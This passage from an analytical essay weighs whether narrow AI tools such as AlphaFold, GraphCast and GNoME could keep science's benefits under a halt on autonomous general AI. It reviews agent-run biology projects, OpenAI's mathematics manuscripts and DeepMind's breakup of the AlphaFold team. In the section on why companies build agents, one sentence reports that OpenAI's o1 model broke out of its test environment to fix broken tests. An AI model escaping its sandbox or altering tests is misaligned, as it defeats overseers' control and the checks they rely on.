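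People chose the question, the candidate proteins and the experiments, and decided what the results meant. AlphaFold-Multimer made the predictions, the only part they couldn't do unaided. An autonomous agent could have picked the candidates and run the predictions, but it probably would have saved little time, because animal experiments take much longer than either. So research like this can advance without autonomous agents, as the campaigners claim. It helped that earlier biologists had supplied a short list of proteins, because choosing candidates is much harder when there are billions of them.

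### Agents in charge of the tools

In the Virtual Lab, language-model agents did the kind of computer work that biologists had done in the fertilisation studies. Swanson and colleagues described the system in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Nature, 2025). The agents designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against newer variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. One agent acted as the principal investigator, setting agendas and combining the plans. Others played specialists such as an immunologist and a machine-learning expert, and a critic agent checked for errors. A human researcher gave high-level feedback.

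The agents linked existing programs in sequence. They started from four known nanobodies and used ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, to evaluate mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer then predicted how the mutated versions would fit the virus, and Rosetta, an older protein-modelling program, refined the results. A weighted score combining the results yielded 92 candidates for laboratory testing.

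Bacteria made the nanobodies at high levels, and some nanobodies bound to the new variants. A version of Nb21 with four mutations gained binding to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and a version of Ty1, also with four mutations, gained binding to JN.1.

The article's claim that such systems can "autonomously generate and validate functional therapeutic molecules" overstates the result. Binding to a virus is an early step towards a treatment, and the agents needed a physical laboratory to validate anything. A specialist could also have combined the same programs without agents. The Virtual Lab therefore shows that agents can organise such a project, but it doesn't show that they are necessary or how much faster they were than a good human team.

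Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives a better idea of the speed. It describes a campaign to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. Specialist models can already design binders and rank the results, but the company says that experts usually spend days or weeks running them. Anthropic's researchers chose the targets and wrote a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens, or word fragments. They then had Claude run publicly available specialist models for 24 or 48 hours, and approved its requests for things like network access.

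Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. Between 23 and 35 percent of designs bound, depending on the model and setup, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic considers typical. The tests confirmed none of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein.

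The outside testing makes the count of binders fairly trustworthy, but the comparison with other teams is weaker. Anthropic calculated the typical success rate from a public collection of designs by many people, who didn't necessarily have similar resources. Each 48-hour session could use up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. By Aguirre's rough conversion, that is as much as 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or six times the maximum that AlphaFold 2's training chips could have performed during its training.

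The table compares the division of labour in the fertilisation studies and the binder campaign.

| Step | Fertilisation complex | Claude's binder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | People | People |
| Choose or create candidates | People | Claude, using specialist models |
| Predict structures | AlphaFold-Multimer, run by people | Co-folding models, run by Claude |
| Decide which candidates to test | People | Claude |
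| Do the laboratory work | People | People at two outside companies |
| Decide what the results mean | People | People |

Claude replaced the expert who runs the software, but it still relied on specialist models in the same family as AlphaFold. Anthropic also expects better results if expert protein designers guide Claude. A campaigner could therefore accept most of the gain and reject only unsupervised use, although the experts would have to spend some of the time saved supervising.

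### Why companies turn tools into agents

The time saved by removing the expert also gives companies a reason to keep removing people. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues more generally in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that act on their own. Tool AIs would be confined to tasks such as classification and prediction, with people approving and carrying out every action. Supporters of this approach hope to get the same results as agents without the risk.

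His reason is that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Even a prediction task involves choices, such as which data to collect, which calculation to run next and when to stop. On this view, a system that makes those choices and learns from the results should eventually beat one that waits for instructions. Having a person approve each step also slows the work down.

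AlphaFold is a good counterexample to Branwen's claim about intelligence. It learned from a fixed archive and took no actions, yet it beat every other method in the 2020 contest by a wide margin. Claude, an agent, needed specialist models to design binders. But Branwen could reply that someone had to choose AlphaFold's data and design, and that an agent might one day do this better than DeepMind's staff.

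The economic part of his argument looks stronger, and some campaigners agree with it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. The site also argues that training systems to be more effective makes them more driven, whether or not developers want that. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

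The campaigners answer that commercial pressure is the reason for a law. If companies that make tools lose customers to companies that make agents, few will voluntarily refrain from building agents, however good their tools are. Aguirre's strict liability proposal would directly counter this pressure. Branwen's argument predicts what companies will do in an open market, so it doesn't refute a plan to change that market's rules. It does imply that the rules would face constant opposition, because companies in every field where agents save money would have a reason to lobby against them.

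*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses restricting agents while promoting language models as useful and largely harmless tools, but predicts that people will build agents anyway. The better the tools are by then, the faster agents could become dangerous by using the tools' ability to plan. The post even considers whether it would be safer to speed up agents and slow down tools, so that agents have less to use when they arrive. This is speculative, but it points to a risk of a halt that campaigners rarely discuss. If the halt failed after years of progress in tools, it could fail more suddenly. A general model that answers questions adds much more to this danger than AlphaFold, which can't plan.

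### A disputed discovery in virus DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic made a larger claim for agents, announcing in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes, so the comparison drew attention from investors as well as biologists.

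Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why they used agents. Genetic databases double in size every four years. Ordinary software can search them for features that researchers specify in advance, but it misses oddities nobody anticipated. An expert who looks at the sequences can notice those, but no expert can look at billions of sequences.

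Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, they found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. Anthropic says this would take an expert weeks or months.

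SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a Czech account of the research, describes how, at the decisive moment, a supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA next to an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text and flagged an array of repeats, although the scientists' prompt hadn't mentioned repeats. It counted and measured them, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for people to review.

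The scientists then took over the follow-up and did all the laboratory work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledges biologists already knew of the enzyme. The parts claimed to be new are the array of repeats and a partner protein. Nobody knows what the system does, and the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active. The system also lacks the genes that CRISPR uses to make its cutting proteins. "These are very interesting preliminary results", Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN, but he added that they don't demonstrate gene editing.

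Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre suggested two explanations in a CNN report that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Information about his work might have reached the model through training, or the search might have involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. He thought the second was more plausible, and said he couldn't show that Anthropic had deliberately taken anything.

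Outsiders may be unable to settle his complaint, but the argument that autonomous agents aren't necessary doesn't depend on who is right. If Mestre's group had found the system, then people could find it without a swarm of such agents. But his route isn't a clear example of science with narrow tools, because he used Claude extensively in his doctoral research. Both routes used a general model but differed in how much a person directed it.

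Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. He thinks agents are good at needle-in-a-haystack searches and "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit because they had to judge what was interesting. Both descriptions fit the published account. The agents chose which leads to follow, but experts chose a promising family of enzymes to search and recognised that the report was worth testing.

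### Two searches for protein shells

Two projects reported in November 2026 offer a rough comparison, since both teams searched genetic databases for hollow protein structures. One, again from Anthropic, studied vaults, barrel-shaped particles of unknown function that are abundant in animal and plant cells. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by Science, the team used Claude to search 15 billion proteins. It found possible relatives of the main vault protein in 29 large groups of bacteria, four groups of archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria), and viruses that infect bacteria.

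The team put 44 candidate genes into bacteria. Fifteen produced protein that the researchers could purify, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles. One particle, from a virus, had 96 copies of its protein, compared with 78 in human vaults.

Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин*, a Bulgarian report on Claude's role in finding the structure of a bacterial protein, says that a method Claude helped to develop cut purification from about three days to 90 minutes. The first complete structural model took 34 hours, where conventional analysis might have taken several weeks. But an additive that Claude suggested interfered with getting DNA into the bacteria and delayed the study by two weeks. Claude also skipped a standard step in processing the microscope data and produced an inaccurate map, which the scientists had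 to correct.

The other team, at the University of Miami, searched databases of DNA from soil, seawater, sewage and the human gut. Chip's *Białkowe kapsuły na pograniczu życia i wirusów* (2026), a Polish account, says the team combined AlphaFold with language models trained on proteins. The team found a previously unknown group of viruses with features between those of ordinary viruses and encapsulins, the protein compartments that many bacteria use to hold enzymes. Biologists had assumed that cells took these compartments from viruses. The Miami team argues that viruses and encapsulins evolved from each other repeatedly.

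The Miami project shows that researchers using specialist models and their own judgement can still find something new in huge databases. Anthropic's project went further in one respect, because it made particles that nobody had previously shown to form from bacterial or viral genes. Yuzhen Ye, a bioinformatician at Indiana University, thinks Anthropic's project depended at least as much on conventional experiments as on AI. Leonard Rome, who co-discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, found it hard to separate Claude's contribution from the effect of the company's enormous resources. The results appeared in a preprint, which independent experts had yet to review.

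Mestre raised a similar objection to this study. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), a Russian report, he had been using Claude to develop software that models how such proteins assemble into bacterial and viral vaults, and he found the overlap suspicious. Anthropic denies that his work influenced its analyses.

### The mathematics manuscripts

General AI has a much better opportunity in mathematics, because a proof needs no animals or laboratory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive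 consumer service. That is about one family for every eleven problems, but it isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

OpenAI says its collection of 722 AI-written math papers solves or makes significant progress on hundreds of open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a leading open question about how hard some problems are for computers. An independent group of mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted said the batch includes solutions to hundreds of open questions, but the group hasn't endorsed the findings. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts.

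Errors appeared quickly. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after someone identified a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version that software could check. Their logic is probably sound, but mathematicians still have to judge whether each result is new and important. For the other 58 percent, they also have to check the argument. Even if many of those fail, the results that hold up would be a substantial body of mathematics from a general system.

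These results are better evidence for generality than for autonomy. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports, citing Scientific American, that nearly all of them came from one agent responding to one prompt. A mathematician asks a question, the system works for some time, and people read the proof. That is close to the "oracle" that Aguirre would allow. He would put it in tier 2 if it stayed below his computation caps and regulators didn't count hours of unsupervised reasoning as autonomy.

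The manuscripts are a bigger problem for a campaigner who relies on narrow tools. In 2024 AlphaProof, a fairly narrow system, solved school competition problems. Two years later a general model produced plausible answers to research questions in many areas of mathematics. A narrow system might have matched it with enough investment, but the general approach now looks more productive in mathematics.

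### When faster becomes necessary

The biology results don't show that autonomous agents were necessary. People directing AI themselves made comparable findings, and experts could have run the binder models on their own. The agents searched and ran software faster, but most of the time estimates came from Anthropic, which sells the agents.

Speeding up one step of a project shortens the whole project by a smaller proportion. If a year-long project includes two months of searching databases, an agent that cuts the search to a day shortens the project by only about a sixth. Human scientists do all of Anthropic's experiments, and Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly work of a good student. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hasn't ruled out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment, which would make agents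 much more valuable to biology and much harder to describe as tools.

Jonah Cool, who works on life sciences at Anthropic, made a similar distinction in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). He called AlphaFold's achievement incredible but said Anthropic was offering something different, AI that works with teams throughout the scientific process. As he described them, agents would speed up research by taking over slow analysis and coordination so that people could make the discoveries.

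Speed can decide whether anyone makes a discovery at all. If a database holds billions of sequences and experts have time to look at only a few thousand, something important in the rest may go unnoticed for decades. People could in principle find everything eventually, but that wouldn't help someone who needed a treatment based on one of those discoveries sooner.

Campaigners might still get much of this benefit without autonomous agents. In Anthropic's account, Claude found the repeats by reading a stretch of DNA as text. Ordinary software could feed every candidate sequence to a general model in a fixed order, and the model could flag anything odd for a biologist to investigate. This method could not follow a promising lead as agents can, and people would probably have to read many useless reports. A fair test would run it on the same 3,500 candidates with the same model. If the model flagged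 the array again, the discovery would be due mostly to the model's generality, which Aguirre's version of tool AI could keep.

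## Whether other scientific problems could have their own AlphaFold

The campaigners' promise that people can keep most of AI's benefits depends on many scientific problems resembling protein structure. Gus Docker spoke of "a thousand different domains" on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. But DeepMind chose protein structure because it suited AI. John Moult, the co-founder of the CASP contest, recalled in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* that the company wanted a problem on which it could show the world, and itself, whether it had succeeded. AlphaFold's success is therefore weak evidence of how many other problems suit AI.

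### What made protein structure suitable

In *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) explain that DeepMind turned to science after AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, with protein structure at the top of its list. Structural biologists had already spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank for their own research, largely at public expense and long before anyone planned to train a neural network on the data.

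An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, calls protein structure one of biology's most tractable problems. The archive of known structures was large, clean and standardised. DeepMind knew the model should produce a three-dimensional shape like those in the archive, and biologists already had ways to check whether a predicted shape was right. CASP added a blind test, so DeepMind couldn't tune its model to the answers or choose a flattering measure.

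Even so, the data were barely sufficient. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis told James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, that the known structures were "just about enough data" to give the system clues about how proteins fold. If he is right, the same methods might not have worked in 2020 for a science with a much smaller archive.

### Hassabis's conditions

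In the same conversation, Hassabis listed what DeepMind looks for in a problem. It should be possible to describe the problem as "a massive combinatorial space", one too large to search exhaustively. There should be "enough data to learn some sort of model" of that space, a simulator that can generate more data, or ideally both. There should also be "a clear objective that you're trying to minimize or maximize".

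Go meets all three conditions. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, a program can generate as many practice games as it needs by playing against itself, and the rules determine who has won. Proteins have even more possible shapes, but no simulator could produce reliable protein structures in bulk, so AlphaFold depended on the archive.

Hassabis added that "a lot of problems fit that description", but he didn't estimate how many. He named fusion energy, weather, material design and fundamental mathematics, and said DeepMind prefers problems whose solutions open up new branches of research. He has a strong stake in the answer because he co-founded DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs.

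Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, has no such stake and gives similar conditions in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He argues that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because they offer vast training data, rapid feedback, and clear right and wrong answers. He thinks curing cancer fails this test because experiments on living systems take years. His examples also pose a problem for the campaigners, because general language models have made much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. The best tool for a problem that suits AI may therefore not be a narrow one.

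### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the strongest case of a second AlphaFold. Conventional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. More computing power and better equations improve these forecasts, but forecasters had few practical ways to improve them directly from the huge archives of past weather.

Google DeepMind's GraphCast learns from those archives instead. It takes the current state of the world's weather and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). It then uses that prediction as the current state and repeats until the forecast reaches ten days. Each state covers about a million grid points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator, with 227 values at each point, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights.

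The developers trained GraphCast on 39 years of records, from 1979 to 2017, and tested it on later weather. They compared it with HRES, the best single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many national weather services rely on. GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. Most of its failures were in the stratosphere, and with the two highest levels excluded, it was more accurate on 99.7 percent of the remaining combinations. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while HRES took about an hour.

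GraphCast had an advantage in this comparison. Its training penalised large errors heavily, so it learned to make smooth, average forecasts when the outcome was uncertain, which kept the error low but blurred the forecast. Lam's team therefore blurred each set of forecasts in whatever way most reduced its error. GraphCast was still more accurate in 88 percent of the comparisons.

Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips. Even at the chips' full rated speed, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a fifty-thousandth of the cap Aguirre proposes. GraphCast is as narrow and passive as AlphaFold, and his plan would hardly affect it.

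ECMWF soon built its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), with the first prototypes dating to early 2023 (ECMWF, 2026). The model went into daily service on 25 February 2025, and ECMWF (2025) announced that making a forecast with it used about a thousandth of the energy. In July 2025 the centre added an ensemble version, which runs 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes.

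Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS typically has errors 5 to 15 percent lower than the centre's physics-based system for forecasts several days ahead. For rain, the improvement amounts to between half a day and a full day of extra warning. AIFS also predicts the position of tropical cyclones much better, but it tends to underestimate their strength, which is a serious problem when people have to decide whether to evacuate.

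Weather forecasting still needs physics-based models. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS works at a resolution of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics-based model, which the centre calls "indispensable" for fine detail and for linking the atmosphere to other parts of the Earth system. The AI models are also trained on data produced with a physics-based model. Observations since 1979 don't cover the temperature at every height over every ocean, so ECMWF uses such a model to combine them into a complete record. Lam and colleagues stress that their method depends on this kind of data and shouldn't be seen as a replacement for traditional forecasting.

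Researchers disagreed for some time about whether AI could forecast extreme weather, which is the weather people most need to know about. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes how one group found AI models worse than physics-based models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, while another found them slightly better on the most extreme 5 percent of heat and wind events. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on comparisons between single forecasts that aim at different things. A model that predicts the average of many possible outcomes, for example, will rarely predict a record. When they compared ensembles over land, the AI models clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat, including record-breaking heat, in every region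 and at every forecast length they considered. Station measurements confirmed this. Their result doesn't cover record cold or wind.

Weather forecasting fits Hassabis's conditions only loosely because it doesn't involve searching a vast space for the best answer. But it has decades of data and equations good enough to fill the gaps, and forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day. These advantages seem to matter more than the size of the search space, which is a better explanation of why scientists want help than of why AI can provide it.

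### New materials

Hassabis and Manyika also counted the discovery of new materials among AI's achievements in their 2024 essay. The best-known example is GNoME, a neural network DeepMind announced in 2023 that estimates how stable a proposed crystal would be. Standard physics software then calculates the energy of the most promising crystals, and the developers add those results to the training data and repeat the process. DeepMind reported 2.2 million new crystals, including about 380,000 that it considered stable enough to be good candidates for synthesis. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them.

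Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reported in 2024 that they had found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Many of the proposed compounds were small variations on known ones, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for most practical purposes.

The dispute is largely about what counts as success. Physics software can calculate whether a crystal should be stable, which gives GNoME a simulator and a clear objective, so the problem meets Hassabis's conditions well. But someone who wants a better battery cares about cost, how easily a factory can make the material, and how it behaves after a thousand charges. A list of stable crystals is a starting point. AlphaFold had an easier target because biologists already wanted the shapes themselves.

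GNoME is weak evidence for a second AlphaFold. The 736 crystals show that some of its predictions describe real materials, but not how many of the others do or how many would be useful. GNoME may still prove valuable, since it gives chemists many more candidates to consider.

### How cells respond to genetic changes

Cell biology has been harder for AI. Biologists can switch off a gene in a cell or make it more active, changes they call perturbations, and measure how thousands of other genes respond. A model that predicted the effects of untested perturbations would save much laboratory work. It would also be a step towards the "virtual cell" that Hassabis has wanted for more than twenty years, a simulation on which scientists could run experiments before confirming the results in a laboratory.

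In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested such models in *Nature Methods* against deliberately simple alternatives. According to *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026), which itself argues for simple methods, they found that a linear model could match or beat deep-learning models on genetic changes left out of the training data. The deep-learning models included large ones trained on data from a great many cells. A linear model only adds up weighted inputs, and scientists had them long before neural networks became popular. Broader comparisons by other groups reached similar conclusions.

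Choosing a fair score is part of the difficulty. Most genes barely react when one gene changes, so a model can look accurate overall by predicting that almost nothing will happen. *The Delta Gap* (2026) therefore scores only the predicted changes. On a widely used set of experiments, a simple linear model outperformed every deep-learning variant it was compared with. Another test used GEARS, a deep-learning model, to find known perturbations similar to a new one, and then copied their effects. The copied effects had a correlation of 0.211 with the real changes, where 1 would be perfect. Using the correct answers to pick the most similar perturbations raised the correlation to 0.592, so better matching could help a lot, but copying would still be far from perfect.

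Some results favour the more complex models. *PerturBench* (2024) tested predictions of what happens when two genes change together. After training on the effects of every single-gene change and 30 percent of the pairs, several models beat the linear model on every measure. The linear model stayed fairly close, which suggests that in most pairs the two genes' effects add together. *STRAND* (2026) describes a model that uses the DNA sequence around each gene. It scored between 7.11 and 7.23 on a measure where guessing would give 5.0, while a linear model did no better than guessing. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) claims a clear win for its own model across eight sets of experiments.

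These claims are hard to compare because teams choose different data and scores, and the developers of the winning models often run the tests themselves. Protein structure prediction had a similar problem before CASP. A blind contest for cell models would help, but it wouldn't supply missing data. Measuring a cell's contents usually kills the cell, so researchers can't follow one cell through a change, and the standard experiments cover a limited number of laboratory cell lines. The current models might improve quickly with more data. So far, despite great effort, a large search space and modern neural networks, they have done little better than an old statistical method.

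### No data bank for cancer

Transformer's article makes the same point about medicine: "There is no Cancer Data Bank." Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and a useful answer could be anything from a small molecule to a therapy made of living cells. AlphaFold always had to produce a shape, but nobody can specify the output for cancer so neatly. Researchers would also have to gather much of the data from patients and animals as the disease develops. There are many notes from older experiments, but laboratories recorded them in different formats and often left out important details.

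Scientists can produce some of the missing data. Jory Bell, who leads AI investments in biology at the venture firm Playground Global, told Transformer that he now favours companies with a new way to create data in areas that have none. Robots can run some experiments on hundreds of tissue samples at once. Governments could also pay for archives designed for AI from the beginning, and no proposal for a halt would prevent this. But some measurements take as long as the biological process itself, and Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, gave the example of a primate's lifespan.

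These limits would also slow an autonomous agent, which could plan better experiments but would still have to wait for the results. Anyone who argues that medicine needs superintelligence because narrow tools lack data has to explain where the superintelligence would get the data.

### What share of problems

The table sets these problems against the two conditions that seem to matter most.

| Problem | Data | Measure of success | Result so far |
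|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | About 170,000 experimental structures in one format | Blind contest against new experiments | Close to experimental accuracy for most single proteins |
| Weather up to 15 days ahead | Decades of global records, completed with a physics model | Comparison with the weather that arrives | Errors typically 5 to 15 percent below the physics model |
| New crystals | Physics calculations that can supply more | Clear for stability, unclear for usefulness | Many candidates, with disputed value |
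| Cell responses to genetic changes | Large experiments on a limited number of cell lines | Disputed | Simple linear models often do as well |
| Cancer treatment | No comparable archive | Years of clinical trials | No comparable model |

Protein structure and weather are on the list because they succeeded, and cancer is there because a critic chose it as a hard case, so the list doesn't show a success rate of two in five. Companies also announce successes more often than failures. Nobody has listed the problems people most want solved and counted how many have suitable data and a clear test.

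The evidence indicates which kinds of problem narrow AI will probably solve, but not what percentage of problems those are. Narrow AI has produced excellent results in at least two important fields, and it will probably do well in others where scientists have collected a large, consistent record and can check a prediction quickly. Where they lack either, as with most diseases, AlphaFold gives little reason to expect a similar tool soon. Hassabis may be right that "a lot of problems" meet his conditions, but GNoME suggests that meeting them is not enough. Docker's thousand domains could exist, but the evidence so far doesn't come close to showing that they do.

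### The company that built AlphaFold

Even for suitable problems, a halt might remove the organisations best able to build the tools. The law would hardly be an obstacle, since the main proposals exempt narrow models or would allow them with little extra paperwork. Losing money and expertise is the bigger worry. Hassabis and Manyika write that DeepMind's founding mission was to build artificial general intelligence responsibly, and that AlphaGo's success persuaded the company that its methods were ready for science. AlphaFold therefore came from people and techniques that a company had assembled in pursuit of general AI.

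DeepMind has since broken up the team. The lab has reassigned most of the original authors, and nearly a quarter of its full-time authors have left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which relays a Financial Times report. Some now work on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and others on enzyme design, fusion or genomics. Several went to Isomorphic Labs. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, moved to a Google team working on AI for coding, then announced he was leaving for Anthropic, where two AlphaFold colleagues are joining him.

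Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, told the Financial Times that the lab had spent nine years organising its work around grand challenges, each with a concrete goal. He said "the strategy has evolved", and DeepMind now also wants to build Gemini-based systems that help scientists in many fields and eventually automate parts of research.

Outside scientists gave a simpler reason. Moult told Scientific American that the company had finished what it set out to do and needed a new mission. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" asked Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard whose group developed methods that AlphaFold built on. A DeepMind spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

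Money may also have played a part. Scientific American reports that Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* considers two explanations for the breakup, that the job was done and that DeepMind is reorganising around the same race as its rivals. Both could be true, since a company has more reason to call a project finished when the next one promises more income.

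Control of DeepMind was changing too. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August Hassabis became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. Three engineers anonymously told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind was losing some of its independence from Google. Hassabis said he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, so his interest in AI for medicine continues.

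### Who has taken over

AlphaFold's users have lost little so far. The database and prediction server remain available, and EMBL, the European laboratory whose bioinformatics institute hosts the database, has renewed its partnership with DeepMind. In 2024 DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3 and let academics use the trained model, and independent groups have since built their own versions. Moult doubts the break-up will have much effect, "because other people are now doing it, too".

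Academic groups have been quick to follow DeepMind. After DeepMind's half-hour presentation at the 2020 contest, a team at the University of Washington used the ideas to build a similar model, RoseTTAFold, before DeepMind had said when it would share its own. In June 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Recursion Pharmaceuticals released Boltz-2. BioWorld reports that it is open source and predicts both the joint structure of a protein and a small molecule and how strongly they bind. According to Scientific American, models of this kind come close to AlphaFold 3 in performance.

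The most advanced work may no longer be public, though. The same article describes a newer, undisclosed model from Isomorphic Labs. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, compared the advance to an AlphaFold 4, but complained that "we know nothing of the details". Outside groups have reproduced what DeepMind published, but they will find it harder to reproduce a method that Isomorphic keeps secret.

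### Whether tools need general-AI laboratories

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would affect only research centred on very large language models (LLMs). "AI is not the same thing as LLMs", he writes, and systems that win Nobel Prizes for work on proteins, beat people at games or drive cars "have very little to do with LLMs".

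Newport doesn't share the campaigners' main fear, that AI might cause extinction. He thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or whether it's possible, but he wants intervention because companies trying to build it behave recklessly. So someone can use AlphaFold to support restrictions without sharing that fear.

Newport is right about the technology, since AlphaFold 2, GraphCast and AIFS are not language models and didn't need one. But he writes about slowing OpenAI and Anthropic, while the campaigners' proposals would also cover Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold. The objection that tools depend on general-AI laboratories is therefore stronger against a worldwide halt than against the slowdown he has in mind.

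DeepMind's record gives that objection some support. The company won the 2020 contest against many groups with far more experience of proteins, and it had money, engineers and computing power that few university groups could match. This shows that concentrated resources mattered, but not that they had to come from a company trying to build AGI. A well-funded institute devoted to protein structure might have done the same, although nobody had created one on that scale.

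Weather forecasting is better evidence that others can build such tools. Lam and colleagues credit earlier work by other researchers, including Ryan Keisler's 2022 forecasting model, which used the same broad type of neural network as GraphCast. ECMWF then developed AIFS and put it into daily use about two years after the first prototypes. It also shares its software, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that a growing number of its member states use it to build their own models. ECMWF benefited from the example of GraphCast, which *MAUSAM* (2025) describes as similar to AIFS in its training. But a public body with no ambition to build AGI could maintain and improve a leading narrow model using the data already in its archives.

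Existing kinds of tool would therefore probably remain well supported under a halt. The risk is greater for the first tool in a new field, when nobody knows whether the problem can be solved and a company may spend years on it without income. DeepMind took that risk with AlphaFold. Its newer strategy relies more on Gemini, so a halt that stopped Gemini from growing would interfere with the science DeepMind now wants to do.

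Some of the AlphaFold researchers now work on coding systems and general models because companies compete there. If a law halted work on the most ambitious general systems, some of that talent and money might return to narrow problems. But investors who had hoped for AGI might withdraw, leaving less money for every kind of AI. No precedent settles which would happen, but campaigners could make the first outcome more likely by asking governments to fund new scientific archives and the teams to use them, as European governments already do for the weather.

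## How much benefit would be given up

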